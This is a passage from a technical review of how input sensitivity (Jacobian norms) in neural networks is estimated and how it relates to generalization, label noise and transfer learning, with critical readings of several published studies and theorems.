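One probe per image is enough only for estimating the average squared norm. The square root of a one-probe estimate is too low on average, by 20% when r = 1, so Novak and colleagues' average of unsquared norms needs many probes per image or an exact calculation. The error is much larger for a maximum, which tends to select overestimates. If 1.2 million images all had a rank-one Jacobian of norm 1, the largest of their one-probe estimates of the squared norm would typically be above 20.

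Much of the evidence for using a single probe comes from training with a penalty on the Jacobian. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found no loss of accuracy when one random projection replaced the full norm. On MNIST, with batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in test accuracy or final Jacobian norm between the exact penalty and versions with one or three probes. Training with one probe took about 1.3 times as much computation as training without the penalty, and at most about twice as much on other networks. In training, the errors average out over many thousands of steps, but a measurement on a few hundred images lacks this averaging.

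### Probes in the input space

The probe can also be an input vector u, with ‖Ju‖² as the estimate. Its variance for Gaussian u is the same, because JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives algorithms for both versions and notes that input probes have the advantage of lying in the same space as the image, which makes it possible to exclude chosen directions. The paper removes the direction of the image x. In a ReLU network without biases, J(x)x = f(x), so that direction contributes ‖f(x)‖²/‖x‖², which reflects the size of the logits. Restricting u to an estimated tangent space would give the average sensitivity along the data manifold.

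Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, use input probes on networks that learn how fast a physical system changes, so that a numerical solver can predict its path. Their penalty compares the network's Jacobian with that of the true equations, using ten Gaussian probes. The three systems they tested had 4, 3 and 256 variables. The exact norm would have taken four products for the first system and three for the second, less work than ten random products, so only the third experiment needed an estimator. They write the quantity as a 2-norm, which usually means the spectral norm, but the estimator gives the Frobenius norm.

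If the true equations are unknown, they replace the product with a finite difference, the change in the output between two nearby inputs divided by the distance between them. The two inputs are successive points on the system's path, so this version measures the response in the direction the system moves, not the average over all directions.

### Power iteration for the spectral norm

Finding the most sensitive direction takes both products.

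1. Draw a random input vector u and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute w = Ju with a forward product.
3. Compute Jᵀw with a backward product and scale the result to length 1. This is the new u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then report ‖Ju‖.

Each round multiplies the component of u along the second most sensitive direction, relative to the first, by (s₂/s₁)². If s₂ is 90% of s₁, 20 rounds shrink it to about 1.5% of its starting value. If the two are almost equal, u converges slowly, but ‖Ju‖ is already close to the true norm. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early underestimates the network's sensitivity.

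Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, estimate the spectral norm at each training point with a power method. They call the root mean square over these points the empirical Lipschitz constant. It is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a weaker one than the maximum. In the earlier example, where the norm is 1 at most images and 100 at one in 10,000, the root mean square is about 1.4. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Khromov and Singh, who report the maximum.

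A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can be computed without derivatives. Khromov and Singh tried the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over pairs of training points. For a small network on MNIST1D, this gave 8.8 after 50,000 passes through the training data, a weaker bound than the largest Jacobian norm, which was 19.4. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of points.

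### What ImageNet costs

The ImageNet training set has about 1.2 million photographs. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the Jacobians for all of them, for one network at one moment in training, takes almost as much computation as a full training run. They compare 1.2 million Jacobians with about 106,000 gradient evaluations in training, each on a batch of 1,024 images. The estimate is higher when counted in backward passes per image, because 1.2 million Jacobians with 1,000 rows each take 1.2 billion backward passes, while training for 90 epochs takes about 108 million.

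| Measurement over all 1.2 million photographs | Products per photograph | Total products | Relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobian, both norms | 1,000 | 1.2 billion | 11 times |
| Spectral norm, 20 rounds of power iteration | 40 | 48 million | 0.44 |
| Frobenius norm, ten probes | 10 | 12 million | 0.11 |
| Frobenius norm, one probe | 1 | 1.2 million | 0.011 |

The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because a training step also computes gradients for the weights. Even so, the exact calculation probably takes as much compute as several training runs, whereas one-probe geometric complexity takes about as much as one pass through the data.

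To check the error from measuring only 200,000 photographs, Khromov and Singh computed the Jacobian norms of a trained ResNet18 at every training photograph, then found the maximum in each of 1,000 random subsets of each size.

| Photographs in the subset | Average shortfall from the full maximum | Standard deviation, relative to the average maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21% | 10.8% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 10.0% |
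| 200,000 | 11% | 8.5% |
| 300,000 | 8% | 7.3% |
| 400,000 | 6% | 6.4% |

They describe the variance as minimal. It is small compared with the 40 orders of magnitude between their lower and upper bounds, but a standard deviation of 8.5% at 200,000 photographs is too large for ranking two networks whose maxima differ by 10%.

A mean would have been far more precise. If the norm varied by 50% from photograph to photograph, 50,000 of them would give the average to within about 0.2%. A maximum depends on the rarest photographs, and nothing in a sample that misses them shows that they exist. In the example with a norm of 100 at one image in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including such an image, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. Missing them lowers the average norm only from 1.01 to 1, but it halves the average squared norm. A sample can therefore also underestimate geometric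 complexity when a few images dominate it.

### Transformers and language models

Vision transformers take pixels as input, so all of these methods apply to them unchanged. A language model takes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so its input cannot change by a small amount. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The derivatives therefore have to be taken with respect to the embeddings or to a hidden state, which is the list of numbers that a later layer computes at each position.

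The units of the input matter here again, because a model with larger embeddings can make the same predictions with a smaller Jacobian. Multiplying the norm by the typical distance between two tokens' embeddings corrects for this. Even with this correction, a small step from a token's embedding is not a realistic change of input, because it almost never reaches the embedding of another token.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 outputs at each position, so computing the exact Jacobian at one position takes 50,000 backward passes. Random probes and power iteration are therefore the practical choices.

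Upper bounds are harder still, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh cite Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) for this result. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors, and the weights are the softmax of their dot products. Suppose the tokens are three single numbers, 0, t and −t, and there are no learned matrices. The output at the first token is 0, and its derivative with respect to that token is (2t² + 1)/3. This is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. Many transformers rescale vectors to a standard size before each attention layer, which limits t, but the rescaling itself has a large derivative for vectors whose entries are nearly equal.

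Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, derive an exact formula for the last step of a language model. Let h be the final hidden state, wᵢ the output embedding of token i, and o the softmax of the logits wᵢ·h. Row i of the Jacobian of o with respect to h is oᵢ(wᵢ − μ), where μ = Σⱼoⱼwⱼ, so

$$\|J(h)\|_F^2=\sum_i o_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2$$

The formula requires no backward pass. For the earlier two-class network, with z as the hidden state, it gives √2 c p(1 − p), as before. However, it covers only the output layer, so a model can have a small norm here and still produce a very different h when one word of the prompt changes. Backpropagating a random probe from the probabilities to the embeddings would include the earlier layers.

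Liu and colleagues divide a chosen tolerance by this norm and call the result the Token Constraint Bound. They take a large bound to mean that the top prediction will withstand changes in h, but the bound can also be large when the probabilities are spread out and the top prediction changes easily. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely and their embeddings lie at distance R from μ, the norm is 0.03R, compared with 0.71R for two equally likely tokens. The bound is therefore 22 times as large for the 1,000 tokens, even though the slightest change in h can alter which of them ranks first.

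Their own data support this. Over 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens and −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. Over 360 prompts on which the model was confident, the bound's correlation with that gap was 0.62. The bound therefore seems useful for comparing confident predictions, but not for comparing them with uncertain ones.

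### Signs of a faulty measurement

In training mode, batch normalization rescales each unit by its mean and variance over the current batch, so every image affects the logits of the others. The shared backward pass, which Hoffman and colleagues' algorithm also uses, then mixes the Jacobian rows of different images. When this happens, an image's norm changes with the other images in its batch. Evaluation mode removes the problem because the layer then uses stored averages. It also turns off dropout, which would otherwise make repeated measurements differ.

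**Kinks.** ReLU has a kink at zero, where PyTorch sets its slope to 0, and an input can land exactly there. In a convolutional network without biases, a filter over a completely black patch outputs exactly 0 if black pixels have the value 0. The computed sensitivity to those pixels is then zero, although brightening one would change the output. If adding faint noise to the image raises the norm sharply, kinks are a likely cause. A norm of exactly zero at many images suggests inactive units instead. Khromov and Singh encountered this in networks with a ReLU after the last layer, whose outputs could all become zero, and replaced that ReLU with a version that has a small slope below zero.

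The largest 16-bit half-precision number is 65,504, and the smallest positive one is about 0.00000006. Squaring a norm of 279, roughly the largest in Khromov and Singh's ResNet18, therefore overflows to infinity, while squaring a softmax norm of 0.0001 gives zero. Rounding affects finite differences sooner, because logits between 8 and 16 are stored in steps of 0.008 and a smaller change may be lost. Recomputing the measures for a few images in double precision shows whether rounding matters.

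**The sample may be too small.** For an average, the standard error across images shows the uncertainty, including the part due to the probes. For a maximum, one can plot the largest norm found so far against the number of images. If the curve is still rising at the end, as in the subsampling table, the result depends on the sample size as well as the network.

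## Testing whether lower sensitivity goes with better generalization

The main evidence that less sensitive networks generalize better comes from Novak and colleagues, who found that the softmax Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap on four image datasets. In later measurements on convolutional networks, this correlation was much weaker. Some theorems also connect sensitivity to generalization, but they give little numerical guidance, and at least one is wrong as printed.

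### Thousands of fully connected networks

The 335,671 networks in the large experiment were trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The randomly chosen settings included size, activation function, optimizer, learning rate (three values), batch size (two values), true or random labels, and initial weights between half and eight times the standard size. For CIFAR-100, Novak and colleagues relaxed the training accuracy filter to 99.9%, which left 2,097 networks.

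Results for the other two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), come from a smaller experiment. It covered every combination of six widths from 100 to 3,000 units, six depths from 2 to 20 layers and four activation functions, with eight random seeds per combination.

The filter excludes networks that have a small generalization gap but are useless as classifiers. For example, a network that gives the same answer for every photograph has a Jacobian of zero. On CIFAR-10 it misclassifies 90% of both the training and test images, so its generalization gap is also zero. Including such networks would strengthen the correlation between sensitivity and the gap. Among networks with 100% training accuracy, the gap equals the test error, so a small gap means a good classifier.

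On all four datasets, networks with a larger average Jacobian norm on the test images tended to have a larger generalization gap. Novak and colleagues call the relationship strong, but they show it only in scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient. It is therefore unclear how much of the variation in the gap the norm accounts for, or whether another measure would do better.

The softmax Jacobian norm is largest where the network is unsure of its answer, so it may predict test error mostly because it reflects that uncertainty. Comparing it with the network's confidence, measured as the average highest class probability over the test images, would test this explanation. Like the norm, this average needs no labels, and it takes only one forward pass. Novak and colleagues did not report it.

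They also don't claim to know why large networks end up less sensitive. They conjecture that a large network can fit the training set in many ways, including many that give low sensitivity, while a small network has to use extreme weights to fit it at all.

### Pairs of networks that differ in one setting

When networks differ in many hyper-parameters at once, a scatter plot can hide what produces the correlation. Novak and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of networks that shared every hyper-parameter except one. They plotted one network's generalization gap against the other's, did the same with the Jacobian norm, and checked which side of the diagonal the pairs fell on.

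| Setting | Smaller gap and smaller norm with | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | true labels | Random labels also change what there is to learn |
| Data augmentation | randomly shifted and flipped images | Few augmented networks reached 100% training accuracy |
| Activation function | ReLU, compared with HardSigmoid | None obvious |
| Batch | small batches | The full-batch networks also used a different optimizer |

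Novak and colleagues found that ReLU networks respond less to their inputs than HardSigmoid networks do. This is the most surprising of the four results, because HardSigmoid is flat outside a narrow range while ReLU grows without limit.

Novak and colleagues had to drop the accuracy filter for the data augmentation comparison, because an augmented network is rarely trained on the original images. Lower training accuracy shrinks the generalization gap by itself. To rule this out as the whole explanation, they checked that every augmented network also had higher test accuracy than its partner.

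The batch comparison is harder to interpret because the only full-batch method in the experiment was L-BFGS, which uses approximate curvature information to choose its steps. Its larger generalization gap and larger Jacobian norm could come from the batch size or from the algorithm.

In all four comparisons, a common cause could explain both the lower sensitivity and the better generalization. Augmentation, for example, gives the network extra information about which changes to a photograph preserve its class. That could reduce both test error and the Jacobian norm without the lower norm contributing to the lower error. Comparing pairs removes the confounding between hyper-parameters, but only experiments that change the sensitivity directly can show whether lower sensitivity causes better generalization.

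### Output variance in convolutional networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the question to convolutional networks and used a measure that needs no derivatives. They add Gaussian noise Δ to a test image, average the resulting change over the K logits, and take the variance over images and noise:

$$S=\mathrm{Var}_{x,\Delta}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(f_k(x+\Delta)-f_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

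For small noise of variance σ² per input, S is about σ² times the average squared length of the gradient of the mean logit. If the gradients of the logits were at right angles to each other, S would be about σ²/K² times the geometric complexity over the test images.

Because S averages over the logits first, it depends only on the mean logit, which has no effect on the class probabilities. In the earlier two-class network, the mean logit is always zero, so S is zero however steep the classifier is. If S predicts anything about a trained network, it does so indirectly, because networks with a steep mean logit tend to have steep individual logits too.

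Forouzesh and colleagues trained convolutional architectures of various widths on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so that they could bring the training loss close to zero. S and the test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic axes. They then compared four measures on VGG and ResNet classifiers with test accuracies of up to 87%. The table gives each measure's correlation with test loss.

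| Measure | On the logits | On the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 0.414 | 0.116 |
| Output variance S | 0.648 | 0.381 |

The measure that Novak and colleagues used is the weakest of the four. The last figure is puzzling. Class probabilities always add up to one, so their average change is zero and S should be zero for every network. Either Forouzesh and colleagues computed S in some other way, or the figure reflects rounding errors.

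These results appear to contradict Novak and colleagues, who found the softmax norm more predictive than the logit norm, but the two studies used the norms to predict different quantities. Novak and colleagues compared them with a gap in accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues compared them with the test cross-entropy, which does. When a network is confidently wrong about some images, its loss on those images and its logit norm both grow in proportion to the logits, while its softmax norm shrinks.

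### Why the loss follows the output variance

Forouzesh and colleagues explain the correlation by splitting the expected squared error on test images into bias, variance and noise. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many training runs. Variance is how much the predictions differ between runs, and noise comes from wrong labels.

In a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = J(x)x, so the logits are the Jacobian's response to the image itself, just as the change in the logits is its response to the noise. If the weights were independent random numbers with mean zero, the two responses would have variances in the ratio σₓ²/σ², where σₓ² is the mean squared input value. S would then determine how much the logits vary between random draws of the weights. Forouzesh and colleagues go on to approximate the softmax by a linear function, neglect the bias and the label noise,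 and treat the cross-entropy L as the square root of half the squared error. The result is

$$L\approx\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}\cdot S\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

They call this approximation crude but find that it agrees surprisingly well with the measurements. The derivation does not really apply to a trained network, because weights fitted to data are not independent random numbers.

The scale of the logits may explain the agreement more simply. Multiplying all the logits by c multiplies S by c², so the predicted loss grows by a factor of c. The actual loss of a confident network also grows by about that factor, as Forouzesh and colleagues point out. Networks that differed only in the size of their logits would therefore lie close to the predicted line, even though they classified every image identically.

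Their own MNIST results support this reading. For two small architectures, they computed correlations with both the classification error and the loss. They repeated this after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

| Correlation between | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| S and test loss | 0.958 | 0.841 |
| S and classification error | −0.757 | 0.087 |
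| Test loss and classification error | −0.797 | 0.137 |

Before scaling, the networks with lower sensitivity S had lower test loss but made more mistakes. After scaling, lower S still went with lower test loss, but S was practically unrelated to the number of mistakes.

Forouzesh and colleagues also compared architectures that a practitioner might choose between. With 450,000 parameters each, a convolutional network had a much lower S and a lower test loss than a fully connected one. Dropout, batch normalization and max-pooling generally reduced both S and test loss. Lower S also went with lower test loss in fully connected networks that predict Boston house prices from 14 features, one of the few tests outside image classification.

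### Predicting the loss before training

S can be computed on an untrained network, and Forouzesh and colleagues found a strong link between this value and the test loss after training. If this held generally, researchers could discard bad architectures without training them.

The link requires two conditions. The initial weights must come from a standard normal distribution, and the networks must have no dropout, batch normalization or max-pooling. For a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs and M hidden layers of H units, the value before training is then

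$$S=\frac{d}{K}\Big(\frac H2\Big)^M\sigma^2$$

For a network with four hidden layers of 500 units, CIFAR-10 images and the noise level Forouzesh and colleagues used (σ = 0.1), S is about 12 billion. Noise that changes each colour value by about 0.1 would therefore move the mean logit by roughly 110,000. He and Xavier initialization, the standard methods of setting initial weights, are designed to prevent this kind of growth. Forouzesh and colleagues say that these methods make S independent of hidden-layer width, so S can no longer distinguish wide networks from narrow ones.

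The prediction therefore probably works by identifying architectures whose logits start out very large and stay large. Practitioners avoid such networks anyway. For networks with ordinary initial weights, S measured before training gives little information about width.

### A bound from the distance to the decision boundary

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2017) bounds the generalization gap in terms of the Jacobian's spectral norm, using the theory of algorithmic robustness that Xu and Mannor introduced in 2012. Here is a simplified version of the argument.

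Suppose a classifier labels all n training images correctly, and each of them is more than a distance r from the decision boundary. Cover the set of realistic images with N balls of radius r/2. Any two images in the same ball are at most r apart. If a new image shares a ball and a true class with some training image, the classifier must therefore label it correctly. It can only fail on combinations of ball and class that contain no training image, and with enough data these are rare. With k classes, Xu and Mannor's theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

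$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2kN\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

If every training image has an output margin of at least m, and the Jacobian's spectral norm is at most L on realistic images and on the lines between them, then r is at least m/(√2 L). A smaller L therefore allows larger balls, so fewer are needed. If the data manifold has D dimensions, halving L divides N by about 2^D.

The bound is useless for a typical image classifier. With ten classes and 50,000 training images, it is below 100% only if about 3,600 balls can cover the inputs. The distance to the boundary in the earlier cat and truck example was 0.2, so two photographs in one ball would differ on average by less than one brightness step per colour value. Hardly any two CIFAR-10 photographs are that similar, so covering the training images alone takes nearly 50,000 balls, and the bound on the gap is at least 370%.

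Novak and colleagues present their correlations as empirical support for this theory, but the support is indirect. The theorem needs a bound on the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a whole region, whereas they measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after the softmax, averaged over individual test images.

### A bound from geometric complexity

Munn and colleagues replaced the worst case with an average. Their theorem requires independent examples from a distribution that satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant C, and a network whose geometric complexity over that distribution is at most a₁. The average logit vector must have length at most a₂. For n examples and k classes, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

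$$P(\text{error})\le\hat R_\gamma+\frac{36\sqrt{k\pi}}{\gamma n}\Big(a_2+\sqrt{\frac{a_1C}{\delta}}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every margin γ > 0. R̂_γ is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with a margin below γ. Apart from R̂_γ, everything on the right shrinks as n grows. Nothing on the right depends on the number of weights or layers.

With ten classes, 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a geometric complexity of 100, C = 1, γ = 1 and a negligible a₂, the second term is 0.18 and the third is 0.02. These would be unusually strong guarantees for a neural network. Munn and colleagues left how tight the bound is to later work.

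The theorem can't be correct as printed, because the narrow spikes from the discussion of Dirichlet energy are a counterexample. Suppose the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution in at least three dimensions, for which C = 1. For any training sample, take a function that is zero except for a narrow spike at each training point, which raises the logit of the correct class to 2γ. Narrowing the spikes brings the geometric complexity and the average logits as close to zero as we like. Every training example has a margin above γ, so the first term of the bound is zero and the second is negligible. The theorem then limits the error to about 2%. But at almost every new point all the logits are zero, so the prediction is a guess, and with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time.

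The faulty step counts the balls needed to cover the functions under consideration. The standard argument treats each function as a list of its n outputs on the training sample and covers the set of all such lists. The proof covers only the range of single outputs, which takes far fewer balls.

A cap on the Lipschitz constant would exclude the spikes, because a narrow spike is steep. This is why the argument of Sokolić and colleagues passes the same test, though it gives a much weaker guarantee.

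### Transfer to new classes

A network trained on one task is often reused for another. The usual method keeps the layers through the last hidden one, whose output is called the embedding, and fits a new classifier on top. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, asked whether networks with a less sensitive embedding transfer better.

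Their theory goes through neural collapse, the tendency of embeddings of the same class to cluster tightly around their mean late in training. They measure it for a pair of classes by the average variance within the two classes divided by the squared distance between the class means, and average this ratio over all pairs. Lower values mean tighter clusters. If the classes are equally common and a Poincaré inequality with constant C holds within each of them, then

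$$\mathrm{NC}\le\frac{C\cdot\mathrm{GC}}{k-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}^2}$$

Here NC is the averaged ratio, GC is the geometric complexity of the embedding and d_ij is the distance between the means of classes i and j. The proof uses the Poincaré inequality to bound the variance within each class by the geometric complexity on that class, then averages over the classes. Multiplying the embedding by ten multiplies GC by 100 and divides the sum by 100, so the right side doesn't depend on the embedding's scale, although GC alone does.

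From this, Munn and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean embedding. Leaving out a term with the Lipschitz constant, the bound is

$$16\,C\Big(\frac1p+\frac1{n_c}\Big)\,\mathrm{GC}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac1{d_{ij}^2}$$

where p is the number of units in the embedding and n_c the number of examples per class. They plot it for a VGG-13 network on CIFAR-10 and find that it fits the measured error fairly closely.

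The plot does not establish a guarantee, for two reasons. First, it uses C ≈ 1,000, the smallest value consistent with the paper's own measurements of neural collapse. The true constant could be much larger, and the bound grows in proportion to it. Second, the factor 1/p is suspicious. Adding always-zero units to the embedding raises p and lowers the bound without changing the classifier or its errors. The inequality therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the embeddings of each class spread evenly in all p directions.

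A third inequality bounds the expected ratio of variance to squared distance for a pair of classes the network was not trained on. Its first term is the bound on neural collapse above, computed on the original classes. The other two terms can be arbitrarily large if two new classes have nearly the same mean embedding. Munn and colleagues argue that this won't happen if each new class is a blend of old ones, as "dog" is a blend of breeds, but they admit that this condition is hard to verify.

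The experiments are more informative than the bounds. They used a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 made for learning from few examples. Its embedding was then frozen and tested on 100 tasks, each with five classes the network had not seen. For each task, a linear classifier was fitted to only five labelled images per class. This procedure was repeated in three sweeps, over seven learning rates, five batch sizes and three strengths of a penalty on large weights, with results averaged over five random seeds. In each sweep, networks whose embeddings had a lower geometric complexity on the original classes were more accurate on the new ones. The same was true for a VGG-16 on mini-ImageNet, although that sweep had only three learning rates.

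This is encouraging evidence that sensitivity is informative beyond the original test set. The effect may not require the new classes to be blends of the old ones, since the new classes in these tests were not obviously blends. However, every network trained for 100,000 steps regardless of its final training loss, and each sweep changed the training procedure along with the sensitivity. The results are shown only as curves, without correlation coefficients. Munn and colleagues also warn that the theory does not carry over to language models, because a language model's vocabulary is usually far larger than its embedding dimension, which rules out the arrangement of class means that neural collapse requires.

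### Designing a fair test

Across a mixed collection of networks, a measure can correlate strongly with generalization and still be useless for a particular decision, even if all the networks have equal training accuracy.

| Network | Jacobian norm | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, 2 layers | 1.2 | 10 |
| Augmentation, 3 layers | 1.0 | 12 |
| No augmentation, 2 layers | 3.2 | 20 |
| No augmentation, 3 layers | 3.0 | 22 |

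The Pearson correlation between norm and gap is 0.96, but it comes entirely from augmentation. In both comparisons between depths, the deeper network has the lower norm and the larger gap, so using the norm to choose the depth would pick the wrong network each time.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which compares more than 40 complexity measures. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It depends only on rankings, so squaring the norm or taking its logarithm does not change it. The correlation is 0.33 over the six pairs in the table. Jiang and colleagues also computed it separately for each hyper-parameter, comparing only networks that differ in that hyper-parameter alone.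 This gives 1 for augmentation and −1 for depth in the table.

Averaging those two figures gives zero, which is a fairer summary than 0.96 but still hides that the measure is perfect for one decision and always wrong for the other. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, arguing that a measure should be judged by how reliably it predicts generalization across different settings.

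For input sensitivity, a test along these lines would have five steps.

1. Choose the hyper-parameters and their values in advance, and train every combination with several random seeds.
2. Stop every network at the same training loss, since equal training accuracy does not fix the logit scale.
3. Compute the softmax norm and the centred logit norm divided by the margin, both on held-out images.
4. Compute Kendall's correlation with the test error for each hyper-parameter separately, and report the worst value as well as the average.
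5. Do the same for simple alternatives, such as the number of parameters and the average confidence on the held-out images.

The fourth step should leave out pairs of networks whose test errors are too close to tell apart. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error of one network's accuracy is about 0.36 points, so a difference of half a point between two networks could easily be due to chance.

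A competition at NeurIPS 2020 was a test of this general kind. Entrants had to use only trained image classifiers and their training data to predict how well the classifiers generalized. Some of the best entries measured how networks responded to realistic perturbations. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, the runners-up, measured how much a network's output changed when they augmented its training images. The winners, Natekar and Sharma, combined a measure of how well a network's internal representations separate the classes with its accuracy on blends of training images. This fits with Mouton and colleagues getting better results when they restricted movement to the directions in which the training images vary.

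Passing every step would support the measure only for image classifiers. In arithmetic, changing one digit in a sum changes the answer, so a good network has to be sensitive to that change, and a test could well find that less sensitive networks generalize worse.

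## Reading sensitivity when labels are noisy or the width changes

A low Jacobian norm can mean that a network fits its training data smoothly, or that it has not fitted the data at all. Label noise and changes in width can both affect which of these is true, so the norm can rise with label noise in one study and fall in another.

### The slope that a wrong label requires

By the earlier argument linking distances to derivatives, a network with different outputs at two images x and x′ satisfies, at some point z on the straight line between them,

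$$\|J(z)\|_2\ge\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Suppose two similar cat photographs are a distance of 4 apart and one is mislabeled "truck". If the network memorizes the mistake and the logit of the given label leads by 5 at each photograph, the cat logit minus the truck logit drops by 10 between them. The gradient of this difference must then have a length of at least 2.5 somewhere on the way. For a real truck photograph at a distance of 20, the same drop requires a gradient length of only 0.5.

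The required slope shrinks with the lead. If the given label leads by only 0.01 at each photograph, the network still has 100% training accuracy, but the required slope is 0.005. Fitting noisy labels therefore forces the function to be steep only when the training loss is also low. Even then, the steep part may lie between the photographs, as on the earlier ramp, so experiments are needed to tell whether memorization raises the norm at the data points.

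### Two experiments with opposite results

In paired comparisons, Novak and colleagues found larger Jacobian norms with random labels than with true ones. Dherin and colleagues, however, found that geometric complexity fell as the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 25%, both for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for a six-layer fully connected network on MNIST. The two groups' CIFAR-10 experiments differ in almost every measurement choice.

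| | Novak and colleagues | Dherin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | all true or all random | 0, 5, 10, 15 or 25% wrong |
| Passes through the training data | about 670 or more, for batch training | at most 32 |
| Time of measurement | end of training, at 100% training accuracy | time of highest test accuracy |
| Output and points | probabilities at test images | logits at training images |
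| Effect of noise on the measure | rises | falls |

The most important difference is probably when sensitivity is measured. Networks tend to learn what the images of a class have in common before they memorize individual errors. Gamba and colleagues saw this in networks just large enough to fit CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Test error first fell quickly, then rose while the networks slowly fitted the remaining examples and their Jacobian norms kept growing. So a network at its highest test accuracy has probably not memorized most of the wrong labels.

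Noise should lower the logit norm of such a network just by shrinking its logits. If a share α of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the nine other classes, the loss is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 1 − α and each other class α/9. The true class's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(9(1 − α)/α), which is 5.1 at 5% noise and 3.3 at 25%. Shrinking all the logits in that proportion cuts geometric complexity by about 59%. Dividing by the margin, as in the earlier comparison of scales, would show how much of the measured fall remains.

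Dherin and colleagues offer a different explanation. They cite a result that, with a squared-error loss, adding fresh noise to the labels at each training step keeps the output's gradients with respect to the weights small, and they argue that this helps keep the gradients with respect to the inputs small too. But in their experiments, the wrong labels were set before training and never changed. The cited result may not apply, because a network can memorize wrong labels that stay the same but not noise that changes at each step.

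### The memorization threshold

Khromov and Singh propose a rule that could accommodate both findings. They imagine a task in which the label is 1 when a number x is positive and −1 otherwise, and then replace every label with 1 or −1 at random. A network that cannot memorize the random labels does best by predicting 0 everywhere, and that function has a Lipschitz constant of 0. They hypothesize that sensitivity rises with noise as long as the network can fit the noise, and falls past a memorization threshold that depends on the network's size.

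A variant of their example lets us quantify both regimes. Suppose the inputs are spaced 0.01 apart on two intervals, [−1.5, −0.5] with label −1 and [0.5, 1.5] with label 1, and each label is flipped with probability q. One model connects all the points with straight segments. The other is constant on each interval and linear across the gap, so under squared-error loss it predicts the mean label on each interval, ±(1 − 2q).

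| Labels flipped | Steepest slope, joining every point | Neighbouring pairs with different labels | Slope across the gap, one value per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 10% | 200 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 200 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 50% | 0 |

For the model that joins every point, a single flipped label raises the largest slope a hundredfold, and further flips do not change it. But the average squared slope keeps growing with more flips, because more segments are steep. An average should therefore respond more gradually to label noise than a maximum.

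To test the hypothesis, Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10, from 5 to 40 channels in the first layer (about 10,000 to 609,000 parameters). They shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the images, in steps of 10%. About a tenth of the shuffled labels remained correct by chance. They trained each network for at least 1,000 passes, stopping when the loss gradient became small or after 20,000 passes. They then measured the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian over the training set.

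At a fixed width, the input Jacobian norm rose with label noise and then fell, as the hypothesis predicts. The turning point moved towards larger networks as the noise increased, as the interpolation threshold also does. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

The increase with random labels agrees with the results of Novak and colleagues, whose networks had all fitted their labels. It appeared in the logits at training images, so it is not specific to the softmax or to test images.

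Applying the rule to Dherin and colleagues' result takes an extra step. A ResNet18 of standard width has about 11 million parameters, easily enough to memorize 25% wrong labels on 50,000 images, so the fall they found cannot come from a lack of capacity, though it could come from a lack of training time. If so, what matters is whether the network has fitted the noise by the time of measurement, regardless of whether size or time prevents it. I think this reading is probably right, but a direct test would have to follow the same network from its best test accuracy until it has memorized the wrong labels.

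Training time may also affect the results in the grid. Khromov and Singh set a high minimum number of passes because small networks need many updates to move away from their starting weights, especially with noisy labels. Some of the low norms at high noise may come from networks that had barely begun to learn.

### Double descent in the measures

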